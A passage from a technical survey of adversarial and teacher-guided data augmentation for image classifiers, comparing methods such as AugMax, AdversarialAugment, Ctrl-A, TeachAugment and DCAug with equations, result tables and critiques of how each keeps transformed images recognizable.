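| 3 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

After the fifth step, the classifier predicts "dog" and the search ends. Chain B alone would have given a loss of 1.31, so early stopping leaves the image's loss well below the worst case. The step size also limits the search, since with three chains and ten steps no chain's weight can exceed about 0.91.

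But the original's share has fallen to zero. In AugMix, the original image helps protect the label, but AugMax's search removes it whenever doing so raises the loss. AugMax also applies cross-entropy to both the original and the hard blend, so it directly trains the network to call the blend a cat, even if little of the cat remains.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Network | Crops and flips | AugMix | AugMax |
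|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.75% | 89.49% | 90.36% |
| Wide-ResNet-40-2 | 73.71% | 89.01% | 90.67% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 71.70% | 89.08% | 92.11% |

The gains over AugMix on CIFAR-100-C were 1.8 to 3.5 points, but on ImageNet-C, a ResNet-18's mCE only fell from 83.08% to 82.56%. Its accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 0.44 points. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix, and a seventh as long as standard adversarial training on pixel changes.

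Part of the improvement comes from changes Wang and colleagues made to the network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals. The new layers keep separate statistics for original and altered images and rescale part of the signal for each image individually. Over three runs with the Wide-ResNet, these layers alone raised AugMix's result from 89.01% to 89.74%, and searching for hard blends raised it to 90.67%. The search accounts for a little over half of the gain. With a simpler version of the layers, the search's advantage over AugMix was within the margin of error.

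Wang and colleagues also tried searching over the strengths of the operations. AdvMix draws five random sets of strengths, keeps the set with the highest loss and blends at random. AdvMax searches both the strengths and the blending weights, and adds an attack that warps the image. They tested all of these with a ResNet-18.

| Method | What it searches | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
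| Crops and flips | nothing | 77.99% | 48.46% |
| AugMix | nothing | 78.23% | 62.67% |
| AugMax | blending weights | 78.52% | 64.02% |
| AdvMix | strengths | 72.36% | 56.89% |
| AdvMax | strengths, weights and warping | 56.61% | 38.65% |

AdvMix and AugMix take their augmentation strengths from the same ranges, so AdvMix can only produce images that AugMix could also produce. Picking the worst of five still lowered scores by almost six points on both test sets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a poor balance of diversity and hardness. The drop would also be explained if some images no longer matched their labels, but they didn't check for this. Either way, a range that works well with random draws can be too wide for a search.

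### Learned models of snow, haze and light

Combining rotations and colour changes cannot produce an image that looks like a snowstorm. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) replaces the list of operations with a model of natural variation, a function $G(x, \delta)$ that returns image $x$ under conditions $\delta$. This function is a known formula for rotation, but for snow on a traffic sign it is a generative network trained on data. Training then works like adversarial training on pixels, except that it searches a permitted set $\Delta$ for the worst conditions for each image.

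A sign in heavy snow differs from the same sign in sunshine by far more than any limit on pixel changes would allow, but it is still the same sign. In the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which includes this work, Robey (2024) reports gains of up to 20–30 percentage points over networks trained against small pixel changes, on tasks with altered contrast or brightness. Networks trained on light snow gained up to 15 points in heavier snow. These are the largest gains, and part of the advantage comes from knowing in advance what kind of change to expect, since the competing networks had no model of snow or contrast.

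The same model can supply random conditions instead of the worst ones, and the 2020 paper develops both a data augmentation algorithm and an adversarial one. The choice affects how many training images have wrong labels. Suppose $\Delta$ contains light, medium and heavy snow, the loss is always highest in heavy snow, and heavy snow completely hides the sign in 10% of photographs. Random sampling uses heavy snow a third of the time, so about 3% of the training images have no visible sign. Worst-case training always uses heavy snow, which raises the share to 10%. A learned model may also alter the sign itself while adding snow, in which case the objective would still use the old label.

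### Perturbing the weights of an image-to-image network

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) compared worst-case and random changes directly. Its method, AdversarialAugment (AdA), needs no model of any particular condition. It uses an image-to-image network, such as EDSR, which sharpens and enlarges images, or CAE, which compresses and restores them. Small changes to such a network's weights spread errors over the whole output. Changing EDSR's weights shifts colours but preserves fine detail, while changing CAE's also blurs the image and adds a faint grid.

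For each training image, AdA searches for the weight changes that most raise the target model's loss. If $\phi_i$ are the original weights of layer $i$, $\delta_i$ the changes to them and $c_{\phi+\delta}$ the altered network, the search solves:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f_w(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)), y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \nu \lVert \phi_i \rVert \text{ for every layer } i$$

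Without the limit, the search could set $\delta_i = -\phi_i$, which would cancel the weights and could blank the image. With $\nu = 0.015$, the value for CIFAR-10, a layer whose weights have length 20 can move by at most 0.3. The search starts from a random change and takes ten gradient steps. After each step, it shrinks any layer's change that exceeds the limit.

A small change in the weights can still distort an image badly, so AdA has a second check. It compares the result with the original using SSIM, a similarity score based on local brightness, contrast and structure. If the two differ too much, AdA blends the altered image $\hat{x}$ back towards the original:

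$$x_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,\hat{x}$$

It measures the difference at nine values of $\gamma$, fits a curve to the results and estimates how much of the alteration it can keep. The check limits how much the image changes visually but does not test whether the class is preserved, so an image can pass even if a small object has disappeared from it.

The table shows how adding AdA to other methods affects ResNet-50 networks, with lower values being better. DeepAugment also distorts the insides of EDSR and CAE, but with hand-designed random operations, such as negating weights or setting them to zero. AdA used EDSR on CIFAR-10 and four networks on ImageNet.

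| Other augmentation | CIFAR-10-C error, without AdA | with AdA | ImageNet-C mCE, without AdA | with AdA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 29.37% | 15.47% | 82.40% | 75.03% |
| AugMix | 12.26% | 9.40% | 77.12% | 72.27% |
| DeepAugment | 11.94% | 12.37% | 73.04% | 65.54% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99% | 7.83% | 70.05% | 62.90% |

AdA helps in every ImageNet row, but on CIFAR-10 it adds almost nothing when DeepAugment is already used. On ImageNet, the best combination lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 69.3%, from 71.6% without AdA and 74.9% with crops and flips alone.

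To isolate the effect of the search, Calian and colleagues trained a network on the random starting changes, without any gradient steps. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 28.35%, hardly better than with crops and flips. Two gradient steps reduced the error to 17.91% and four reduced it to 14.91%, but more steps didn't help. Accuracy on ordinary images also improved, from 91.0% with random changes to 93.4% with ten steps.

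This advantage for worst-case search is much larger than AugMax's over AugMix, probably because the random alternative is so weak. EDSR has almost 1.4 million weights, and a small random change to all of them is unlikely to alter a picture in any interesting way, whereas the search finds the rare changes that do. DeepAugment's random distortions, which people chose because they visibly alter images, gave a lower error on CIFAR-10-C than AdA did alone. So the experiment shows that search is valuable when random changes seldom have any effect, but not that changes found by search beat well-designed random ones.

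### What "consistency" means in the theorem

Calian and colleagues also prove that an idealized form of AdA is "consistent" in the statistical sense, meaning that the classifier's expected error on corrupted images falls to zero as the amount of data grows. Consistency does not mean that the altered images agree with their labels.

The proof assumes that a perfect classifier $f^*$ exists and gives the same answer before and after every change in the search space, so that $f^*(x) = f^*(c_\phi(x))$. It also assumes that the space covers every corruption that will later appear in the classifier's inputs. If both assumptions hold, training on the worst case works in the limit of unlimited data, but the theorem cannot establish whether they hold for a real search space.

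The researchers tested the second assumption by adjusting EDSR's weights to reproduce the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The average SSIM was 0.91, with brightness and snow among the poorest matches. They did not test the first assumption on images, but they proved a weaker result that allows it to fail sometimes. If 2% of images lie so close to another class that a safe change could move them into that class, and 3% of future corruptions fall outside the safe set, the error is at most 5%. This result still requires training to use only safe changes.

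### Setting the range by feedback

AugMax and AdA fix their limits before training, while *Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its limits during training. Ctrl-A applies two random operations to each image at random strengths, rather than searching for the worst case. Each operation has its own maximum strength, which Ctrl-A adjusts every five epochs.

To set a ceiling, Ctrl-A applies the operation at ten strengths to 1,000 validation images, $V$, and measures how much of the current network's accuracy remains. For operation $O_i$ at strength $\gamma$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

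$$R_i(\gamma) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(O_i(V;\gamma))}{\mathrm{Acc}(V)}$$

The ceiling is the strength at which $R_i$ falls to $\xi$, a threshold that is the same for all operations. $R_i is similar to Affinity, but it is a ratio rather than a difference, and it is computed using the network being trained. A tilted image therefore stops counting as extreme once the network has learned to recognize tilted images.

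The threshold depends on $\kappa$, the loss on altered training images divided by the loss on unaltered validation images. A low $\kappa$ is a sign of overfitting. Ctrl-A aims for a value of 2:

$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \xi + (1-\xi)(\kappa - 2)$$

Suppose $\xi$ is 0.9 and the network classifies 90% of the unaltered validation images correctly. The strength of each operation may then increase until accuracy drops to 81%. If that happens at a rotation of 30°, training uses rotations of up to 30° in either direction. If $\kappa$ turns out to be 1.5, the threshold falls by 0.05 to 0.85 and accuracy may drop to 76.5%, so the range of rotation widens.

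Ctrl-A never lets $\xi$ fall below 0.5, which should exclude any strength at which a single operation destroys most of the images. Because the test uses validation images, the network cannot pass it by memorization.

The table compares Ctrl-A with TrivialAugment on the same list of operations, averaged over five runs.

| Test | TrivialAugment | Ctrl-A |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual training | 97.60 ± 0.07% | 97.53 ± 0.08% |
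| CIFAR-10, 500 epochs, no Cutout | 97.89 ± 0.18% | 98.20 ± 0.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.03 ± 0.22% | 84.39 ± 0.23% |
| SVHN | 98.13 ± 0.05% | 98.33 ± 0.07% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.74 ± 0.24% | 70.55 ± 0.29% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.36 ± 0.25% | 72.14 ± 0.75% |

The gains are small, and feedback may not explain all of them, because Ctrl-A applies two operations per image and TrivialAugment applies one. When Ctrl-A used only one, it reached 98.01% in the long CIFAR-10 run, which is within the margin of error of TrivialAugment's result. Christensen and colleagues found better evidence for the feedback when they gradually removed the Cutout squares that CIFAR-10 training normally includes. TrivialAugment's accuracy fell, while Ctrl-A strengthened its other operations and kept nearly the same accuracy. Ctrl-A adds about 10% to training time. Christensen and colleagues lacked the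 hardware to test it on ImageNet.

### One range for every image

Each of these methods applies the same limits to every image, although images differ greatly in how much they can be changed without changing class. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues show a colour change that puts a bird in a different class.

Limits also transfer poorly between datasets. When AdA used CAE on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.2% to 75.2%. Calian and colleagues suspect that CAE's blurring severely distorts 32×32 images even when the weights barely change. They consider CAE very useful on ImageNet, where the best result came from a mixture that included it. Used alone, though, it worsened the ImageNet-C score, raising mCE from 82.4% to 86.4%.

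Feedback doesn't solve this problem, because Ctrl-A's ceilings depend on average accuracy. If an operation ruined every image in one of ten equally common classes and didn't affect the other nine, $R_i$ would still be about 0.9, and the operation would pass as soon as the threshold dropped below that. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, using rotated digits as an example, and suggest a separate ceiling for each class. That would need more validation data, since 1,000 images provide only about five for each of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes.

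Ctrl-A also tests operations one at a time but applies them together. In the long CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy was highest with two operations per image and fell substantially with five. Christensen and colleagues suspect that shifts, slants and rotations that are harmless separately can together leave little of the original image.

Narrower limits can also reduce accuracy. With the milder ranges that RandAugment uses, Ctrl-A soon raised its ceilings to the maximum allowed, and the network still overfitted. Its accuracy in the long CIFAR-10 run was 97.76%, compared with 98.20% for the wider ranges.

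Any single range will be too wide for some images or too narrow for others. If one cat sits in the middle of its picture and another at the edge, a shift of 12 pixels may leave the first in full view and remove most of the second. A limit of 4 pixels keeps both cats in view but excludes useful variation in the first picture. The alternative is to widen the range and reject images that have been changed too much, which requires a way to judge each image separately.

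## Using a second classifier to judge what is still recognizable

*TeachAugment* (Suzuki, 2022) uses a second classifier, the teacher, to judge whether a transformed image is still recognizable. It searches for transformations that raise the target model's loss while keeping the teacher's loss low. For example, a tilted image of a cat is useful for training if the teacher classifies it correctly and the target model does not. A blank image raises the loss of both networks, so it doesn't improve the search objective.

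### Hard for one network, easy for the other

Let $a_\phi$ be a transformation with adjustable settings $\phi$, $f_w$ the target model and $f_{\hat w}$ the teacher. The objective is:

$$\max_\phi \; \min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(f_w(a_\phi(x)), y) - L(f_{\hat w}(a_\phi(x)), y)\,\big]$$

The teacher's loss affects only the choice of transformations. The target model still trains with cross-entropy on the altered images and their original labels. If the target model gives the label a probability of $p$ and the teacher gives it $q$, the target model's loss exceeds the teacher's by $\log(q/p)$. This difference is 2.08 for a picture of a tilted cat with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, and zero for a blank image with both at 0.1.

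Training alternates. The target model takes several gradient steps while the transformations stay fixed. The transformations then take one step on a new batch, in the direction that increases the difference. Suzuki's preferred teacher is an EMA teacher, which moves a thousandth of the way towards the target model after each of the target model's steps:

$$\hat w \leftarrow 0.999\,\hat w + 0.001\,w$$

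*Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) introduced this kind of teacher to supply training targets for unlabeled images. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations of individual steps, so the teacher's predictions tend to be steadier than the target model's.

Unlike Adversarial AutoAugment, TeachAugment can adjust its transformations by ordinary gradient steps, because two small neural networks replace the list of operations. The colour network changes each colour value $x$ of a pixel to $\alpha x + \beta$ and folds any result outside the valid range back into it. It computes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the pixel's colour, the image's label and random noise. The geometric network uses the label and noise to produce an affine transformation, which can rotate, shift, scale and slant the image at once. At the start of training, both networks leave the image unchanged.

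Suzuki presents the method as needing no careful tuning to keep images recognizable, but its transformations still have fixed limits. No entry of the affine transformation can move more than 0.25 from its starting value, so a pure rotation cannot exceed about 14°. The colour limits give much less protection, so the teacher matters most for colour. $\alpha$ can vary from 0.6 to 1.4, and $\beta$ can add or subtract at least 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.35 - 0.7x$, every value becomes 0.35 and the picture turns a uniform grey.

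### Why a confident model gives the search no direction

With ordinary cross-entropy, the search gets almost no gradient from images that the target model finds easy. A classifier computes $p$ from raw scores called logits. If $z$ is the logit of the labelled class and $S$ is the sum of the exponentials of the other logits, then:

$$p = \frac{e^z}{e^z + S}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d(-\log p)}{dz} = -(1-p)$$

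At $p = 0.99$, the gradient on this logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. Every gradient that reaches the transformations passes through the logits, so the search barely changes the transformations when it should be making the images harder.

Suzuki's remedy, called a non-saturating loss, comes from generative adversarial networks, which also train two networks against each other. When updating the transformations, the search maximizes $\log(1-p)$ instead of $-\log p$. Both rise as $p$ falls, but the new gradient is:

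$$\frac{d\log(1-p)}{dz} = -\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = -p$$

At $p = 0.99$ its size is 0.99. With a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, Suzuki's replacement loss lowered the error from 18.7% to 17.4%. The baseline without any search had an error of 18.4%, so with the original loss, the teacher-based objective was worse than no search.

The replacement also changes how the search ranks images. Ignoring a slight smoothing of the labels, the search now maximizes $\log(1-p) + \log q$, the logarithm of $(1-p)q$. The table compares the two versions on four made-up images.

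| Image | Target model, $p$ | Teacher, $q$ | Original score, $\log(q/p)$ | New score, $\log((1-p)q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cat | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −4.62 |
| Blank frame | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −2.41 |
| Cat that both networks half recognize | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Tilted cat that only the teacher recognizes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.08 | −0.33 |

Both scores rank the tilted cat highest. The original score ranks the blank frame and the unaltered cat equally, but the new one ranks the blank frame higher. So if a search using the new score finds no image on which the networks disagree, it will select a ruined image over an easy one.

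### Bounding the loss or penalizing the change

Two earlier methods protect images without a teacher. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PointAugment*, put a limit on hardness. They worked with point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional shape as a set of points. If the original shape has loss $L(x)$, the altered shape $x'$ should have a loss of at most $\rho L(x)$, where $\rho = e^p$ and $p$ is the classifier's probability for the label on the original. The network that alters the shapes minimizes:

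$$L(x') + \lambda\,\big|\,1 - \exp\big(L(x') - \rho L(x)\big)\,\big|$$

The second term is zero when the altered shape is exactly at the limit. The limit is meant to loosen as the classifier improves, but it does so only at first. The permitted rise in loss is $(e^p - 1)(-\log p)$, which peaks at about 0.45 when $p$ is also about 0.45. It falls to 0.15 at $p = 0.9$ and to 0.02 at $p = 0.99$. A confident classifier therefore gets copies that are barely harder than the originals.

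At $\lambda = 1$, the value that PointAugment uses, the printed formula does not reward hardness at all. Below the limit, its slope with respect to $L(x')$ is $1 - \lambda\exp(L(x') - \rho L(x))$, which is positive for $\lambda = 1$. The slope is also positive above the limit, so the augmenting network can always reduce its loss by making the shape easier. Yet $\lambda = 1$ gave the best result. On ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 shapes, a PointNet++ classifier reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 92.1% at $\lambda = 0.5$, 92.3% at $\lambda = 2$ and 90.7% with conventional random changes. Unless the training code differs from the formula, some of the gain must come from the random noise fed into the augmenting network. A version that rewarded hardness without any limit made training unstable and did worse than the conventional changes.

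Tang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *OnlineAugment*, penalize the transformation itself. They train one network to make affine changes, another to bend the image locally and a third to add noise. Each minimizes:

$$L_{\text{val}} + \lambda R - \beta L_{\text{train}}$$

Subtracting $L_{\text{train}}$, the target model's loss on the altered images, rewards harder images. $L_{\text{val}}$ is the model's loss on a different batch after one training step on the altered images, so it rises if training on them harms the model. $R$ penalizes excessive change.

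For affine changes, $R$ measures how much of the image is missing after the program applies a transformation and then reverses it, and again with the two steps in the opposite order. Zooming in permanently removes the edges of the image, so it incurs a penalty. With only one order, the network learned to zoom out, which is easy to reverse. Using both orders raised accuracy from 82.62% to 84.94% in a test with 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. But the penalty would be zero for turning a 6 upside down into a 9, because turning it again restores the image perfectly.

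The penalties need some tuning because the three networks have seven penalty weights in total, ranging from 0.001 to 10. With those settings, a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained with OnlineAugment had error rates of 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and 16.6% on CIFAR-100. Suzuki later reported 2.5% and 16.8% for TeachAugment. Using a teacher reduced the tuning needed but did not improve accuracy on these datasets.

### The objectives compared

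Suzuki compared three objectives using the same colour and geometric networks and the same Wide-ResNet-28-10. The baseline used flips, crops and Cutout.

| Objective of the search | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Maximize the target model's loss | 3.6% | 19.4% |
| PointAugment's bounded loss | 2.9% | 17.5% |
| Target model's loss minus teacher's loss | 2.5% | 16.8% |

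Pure loss maximization visibly destroyed the images and performed worse than no search. This result is the clearest evidence that a flexible search needs a check that the images are still recognizable, but it is weak evidence about Adversarial AutoAugment, which kept its magnitudes moderate.

The teacher's lead over PointAugment is less certain. Suzuki's version of PointAugment also sets $\lambda$ to 1 and, as printed, computes $\rho$ from the altered image rather than the original, so it is a poor test of rewarding hard images only up to a limit. TeachAugment also depends on three additions besides the non-saturating loss: a penalty on colours outside the dataset's usual range, the reuse of transformation networks saved earlier in training, and label smoothing. With all three removed, TeachAugment's errors were 3.0% and 17.4%, close to PointAugment's. On CIFAR-10, removing only the colour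 penalty had the same effect as removing all three, which leaves the teacher with a gain of 0.1 points over the baseline.

A further experiment shows that the teacher cannot replace limits on the search. Suzuki used the teacher to guide OnlineAugment's transformation networks, which have no fixed range, and left out their penalties. The error rose to 16.7% on CIFAR-10 and 26.2% on CIFAR-100, which Suzuki attributes to the missing penalties. A network with an unlimited range can presumably change an image so much that neither classifier's gradient leads back to a recognizable one.

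Training the target model to imitate an averaged copy of itself is not enough to produce TeachAugment's gains. When Suzuki trained the target model to match the EMA teacher's predictions without any search, the errors were 3.1–3.2% and 18.2–18.5%, about the same as the baseline.

The results are modest compared with those of random policies. TrivialAugment's errors with the same kind of network were 2.5% and 15.7%. *Data augmentation with automated machine learning* (2024), a survey, lists ImageNet accuracies for a ResNet-50 of 77.8% with TeachAugment and 78.1% with TrivialAugment, although the training settings may differ. TeachAugment did better on street scenes, where the task is to classify every pixel. It matched or beat RandAugment and TrivialAugment with all three networks that Suzuki tried, using the same transformation limits as for image classification.

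Training takes about three times as long as usual because each update of the transformations requires a forward and a backward pass through both classifiers. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation via Gradient-Guided and Sample-Aware Influence Estimation* (2025) presents a newer method that sets the augmentation strength for each image by estimating how stable that image's influence on training is. The paper reports higher accuracy than competing methods on Tiny ImageNet, by 0.64 points with a ResNeXt-50, and hardly any extra training time.

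### A stronger teacher is not reliably better

Any classifier other than the target model can act as the teacher. Suzuki trained a Wide-ResNet-40-2 with three teachers. Two of them, another Wide-ResNet-40-2 and the larger Wide-ResNet-28-10, were trained in advance and stayed fixed.

| Teacher | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, same network | 4.4% | 21.3% |
| Fixed, larger network | 3.7% | 21.6% |
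| EMA of the target model | 3.7% | 20.3% |

The larger teacher was better on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Suzuki suspects that the transformations overfit to a fixed teacher. Over thousands of steps, the search can find quirks that make that network give the right label, whether or not a person would agree. An EMA teacher keeps changing, so a quirk may stop working before the search has exploited it.

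A teacher's familiarity with the task may matter more than its size. *Raw Data Matters* (2025) also uses a teacher to judge altered images, and a teacher tuned on the task's data worked better than untuned CLIP, a general model of images and text. *HARD* (2023) still uses a fixed teacher but looks for altered images on which the teacher's internal response stays close to its response to the original while the student's differs. This comparison does not use the label, so it preserves whatever the teacher responds to in the image, including features unrelated to the class.

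### Errors that both networks share

A low teacher loss shows that the teacher still assigns the original label, but it doesn't guarantee that a person could still see the object. Suppose most deer in the training photographs stand in front of trees, and both networks have learned to treat green woodland as evidence for "deer". The colour network could make the deer disappear by changing its brown to the green of the trees. If the teacher still gives "deer" a probability of 0.8 and the target model gives it 0.3, the search treats the result as a useful hard image. The target model then trains on woodland labelled "deer", which strengthens its reliance on the background.

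TeachAugment's transformations receive the label, so they could even create such a shortcut. The colour network might give each class its own faint tint, and both classifiers could learn to read the class from the tint. Suzuki reports no evidence that this happened, and the gains in test accuracy suggest that most images kept their class. But Suzuki judged recognizability from example pictures and did not have people label a sample.

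*Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that different convolutional networks make mistakes on the same images more consistently than different people do. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) attributes this largely to shortcuts in the training data. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a repainted version of it, shared fewer errors than two different networks both trained on ImageNet. A teacher trained on different pictures should therefore be a better check than one with a different design, but TeachAugment's teachers were all trained on the target model's training set.

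Using more varied designs does not solve the problem. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten kinds of network classified the pixels of an image that records many wavelengths of light. Seven or more networks misclassified 30% of the pixels that at least one network got wrong, and all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. Almost all of those pixels belonged to two classes, so some of the overlap may occur because those classes are hard to separate by any method.

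People and networks agree less. Li and colleagues scored how often two observers' errors coincide on LAION-C's distorted photographs, with 0 meaning as often as chance predicts and 1 meaning completely. Scores between people and networks ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) likewise reports that one person's mistakes on distorted images predict another person's better than almost any network's do. Neither study tested a teacher during training, but both used the kind of image a teacher has to judge.

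The altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because people had agreed that each showed a new digit. An ordinary network gave the new label to 80% of the digits when the change affected only a few pixels, but to only 51% when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the range from black to white. A teacher that keeps the old label in such cases accepts an image whose true label has changed. Robust teachers would probably be worse, since robust networks' labels matched people's labels less often.

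### When the teacher is too close to the student

An EMA teacher shares the student's training data and is also an average of the student's past weights, so it can help with the student's recent mistakes but not with older ones. With a decay rate of 0.999, the weights in the average have a mean age of about 1,000 steps. Suzuki's CIFAR training takes about 391 steps per epoch, so the teacher lags the student by roughly two and a half epochs out of 200. If the student learned a shortcut three epochs ago, weights that contain it already make up most of the teacher's average. After eight epochs, they make up about 95%.

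The gap between student and teacher also closes as training ends. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dual Student* that if the student's weights converge, their moving average must converge to the same values. They measured the distance between student and EMA teacher on CIFAR-10 and found that it approached zero, while two separately trained networks stayed apart. Suzuki's CIFAR runs lower the learning rate smoothly, so the student's weights change less and less towards the end.

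Once the two networks are the same, $q = p$. The original difference $\log(q/p)$ is then zero for every image, so it cannot guide the search. With the non-saturating loss, the search maximizes $\log(p(1-p))$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$, so it favors images that the network half recognizes over those it cannot recognize at all. This limits hardness to a loss of about 0.69, much as PointAugment is meant to do, but provides no independent check on the label. A steeply tilted cat and a half-erased one score the same if the network gives both a probability of 0.5.

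This limit might explain much of TeachAugment's success, since the EMA teacher did at least as well as the other two teachers despite being the least independent. Using the target model as its own teacher would test this idea, but Suzuki's comparisons do not include such a run.

A slower average keeps the teacher further from the student but also makes it learn more slowly. *Unbiased Teacher for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021) tried decay rates from 0.5 to 0.9999 and got the best detection at 0.99. At low rates the teacher picked up the student's errors, and at 0.9999 it learned too slowly. The best rate for finding objects in partly labelled photographs may not suit TeachAugment, where a slow teacher might reject images that the student has correctly learned to recognize.

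Freezing the teacher removes the drift. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that keep adapting to damaged photographs without labels. After 20 passes through ImageNet-C, average accuracy was 7.9% for a student guided by an EMA teacher, 31.3% with a frozen teacher and 18.0% without adaptation. After a single pass, accuracy was 27.3% with the EMA teacher and 28.8% with the frozen one, so the problem had not been visible in short tests. An EMA teacher with a decay rate of 0.9999 did better than a frozen teacher over 20 passes but far worse over 100.

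This seems to contradict Suzuki's finding that the EMA teacher is better, but TeachAugment's student always trains on the given labels, which correct it whenever the image still shows its class. Without labels, the student learns from the teacher's predictions, so each network reinforces the other's mistakes. In TeachAugment, this feedback is dangerous only for images that have lost their class, because their labels are wrong.

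Ke and colleagues train two students from different starting points instead of using a frozen teacher or an average. For each image, the student with the more stable prediction guides the other, provided it is also confident. With labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the error from 16.84% to 12.39%. Two such students would be less likely to share an accidental mistake, but if the deer in their training images always stand among trees, both could still learn to predict "deer" from the trees.

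## Scoring diversity against consistency and rejecting extreme changes

A teacher can also check images without guiding a search. *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues, 2023) introduces DCAug, which makes a weak and a strong version of every training image, drawing the strong transformations at random. It scores each version by how hard it is for the target model and how well a teacher still recognizes it, then trains on the version with the higher score. Because each strong version is compared with the weak version of the same image, DCAug can accept a shift for a cat in the middle of a picture and reject the same shift for a cat at the edge.

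### Training for unseen domains

DCAug is meant for domain generalization, which means training a classifier on images from several sources, called domains, so that it works on a domain it has never encountered. For example, a network learns from photographs, paintings and cartoons and must then classify pencil sketches. The usual benchmark, DomainBed, includes these five datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Domains | Images |
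|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 |
| VLCS | 5 | four collections, mostly of photographs | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | 65 | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | wildlife cameras in four locations | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | 345 | six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 |

Each domain is held out in turn while the network trains on the others, and the score is the average accuracy across the held-out domains. The network is normally a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses the same datasets and network.

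Larger magnitudes are worth trying when a model must handle unseen domains. Removing a photograph's colour and giving it extreme contrast brings it closer to a sketch than tilting it slightly does. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues therefore widened TrivialAugment's ranges. They let shifts reach 224 pixels, the full width of the benchmark's images, instead of 32, and raised the limits on changes to contrast, colour and sharpness tenfold. Posterize can keep zero bits of colour, which leaves a black image.

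Such ranges are bound to ruin some images. Two of the paper's 14 operations shift the image, and with these ranges about one image in 14 moves by more than half its width or height.

Average accuracy on unseen domains was 64.2% with weak augmentation (flips, crops and slight colour changes), 64.7% with TrivialAugment's standard ranges and 65.0% with the widened ones. The gain from widening the ranges is about as large as its standard error, judging by the variation between runs. AutoAugment reached 64.9% with much milder ranges. Strong augmentation can also reduce accuracy on unseen domains. When Cho and Chunara trained on a single domain, RandAugment raised accuracy on TerraIncognita from 20.6% to 23.2% but lowered it from 53.9% to 50.0% on OfficeHome and from 76.9% to 72.4% on VLCS.

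### The reward and the rejection rule

For a transformed image $\tilde{x}$ with label $y$, DCAug calculates a reward:

$$R(\tilde{x}) = (1-\lambda)\,R_{div} - \lambda\,R_{con}$$

$$R_{div} = L(f_w(\tilde{x}), y), \qquad R_{con} = L(f_{\hat w}(\tilde{x}), y)$$

Here $f_w$ is the target model, or student, and $f_{\hat w}$ is an EMA teacher with a decay rate of 0.999, as in TeachAugment. The balancing coefficient $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Both terms are losses, so the name $R_{con}$ is misleading. A high $R_{con}$ means the teacher no longer recognizes the image, so the formula subtracts it.

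DCAug keeps the strong version if it scores at least as well as the weak one:

$$x_{\text{train}} = \begin{cases} x_{\text{strong}} & \text{if } R(x_{\text{strong}}) \ge R(x_{\text{weak}}) \\ x_{\text{weak}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the student's loss on the weak version of a cat photo is 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward is $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. A steeply tilted version with losses of 1.5 and 0.4 scores 0.55, so DCAug keeps it. A version that no longer shows the cat, with losses of 2.5 and 3.0, scores −0.25, so DCAug rejects it and trains on the weak version. The table also includes a second photo, with a worse outcome, and two other values of $\lambda$.

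| Image | Student loss | Teacher loss | Reward, $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat, weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| First cat, tilted | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| First cat, ruined | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.40 | −0.25 | −1.90 |
| Second cat, weak | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.025 | −0.10 |
| Second cat, ruined | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.80 | 0 | −1.80 |

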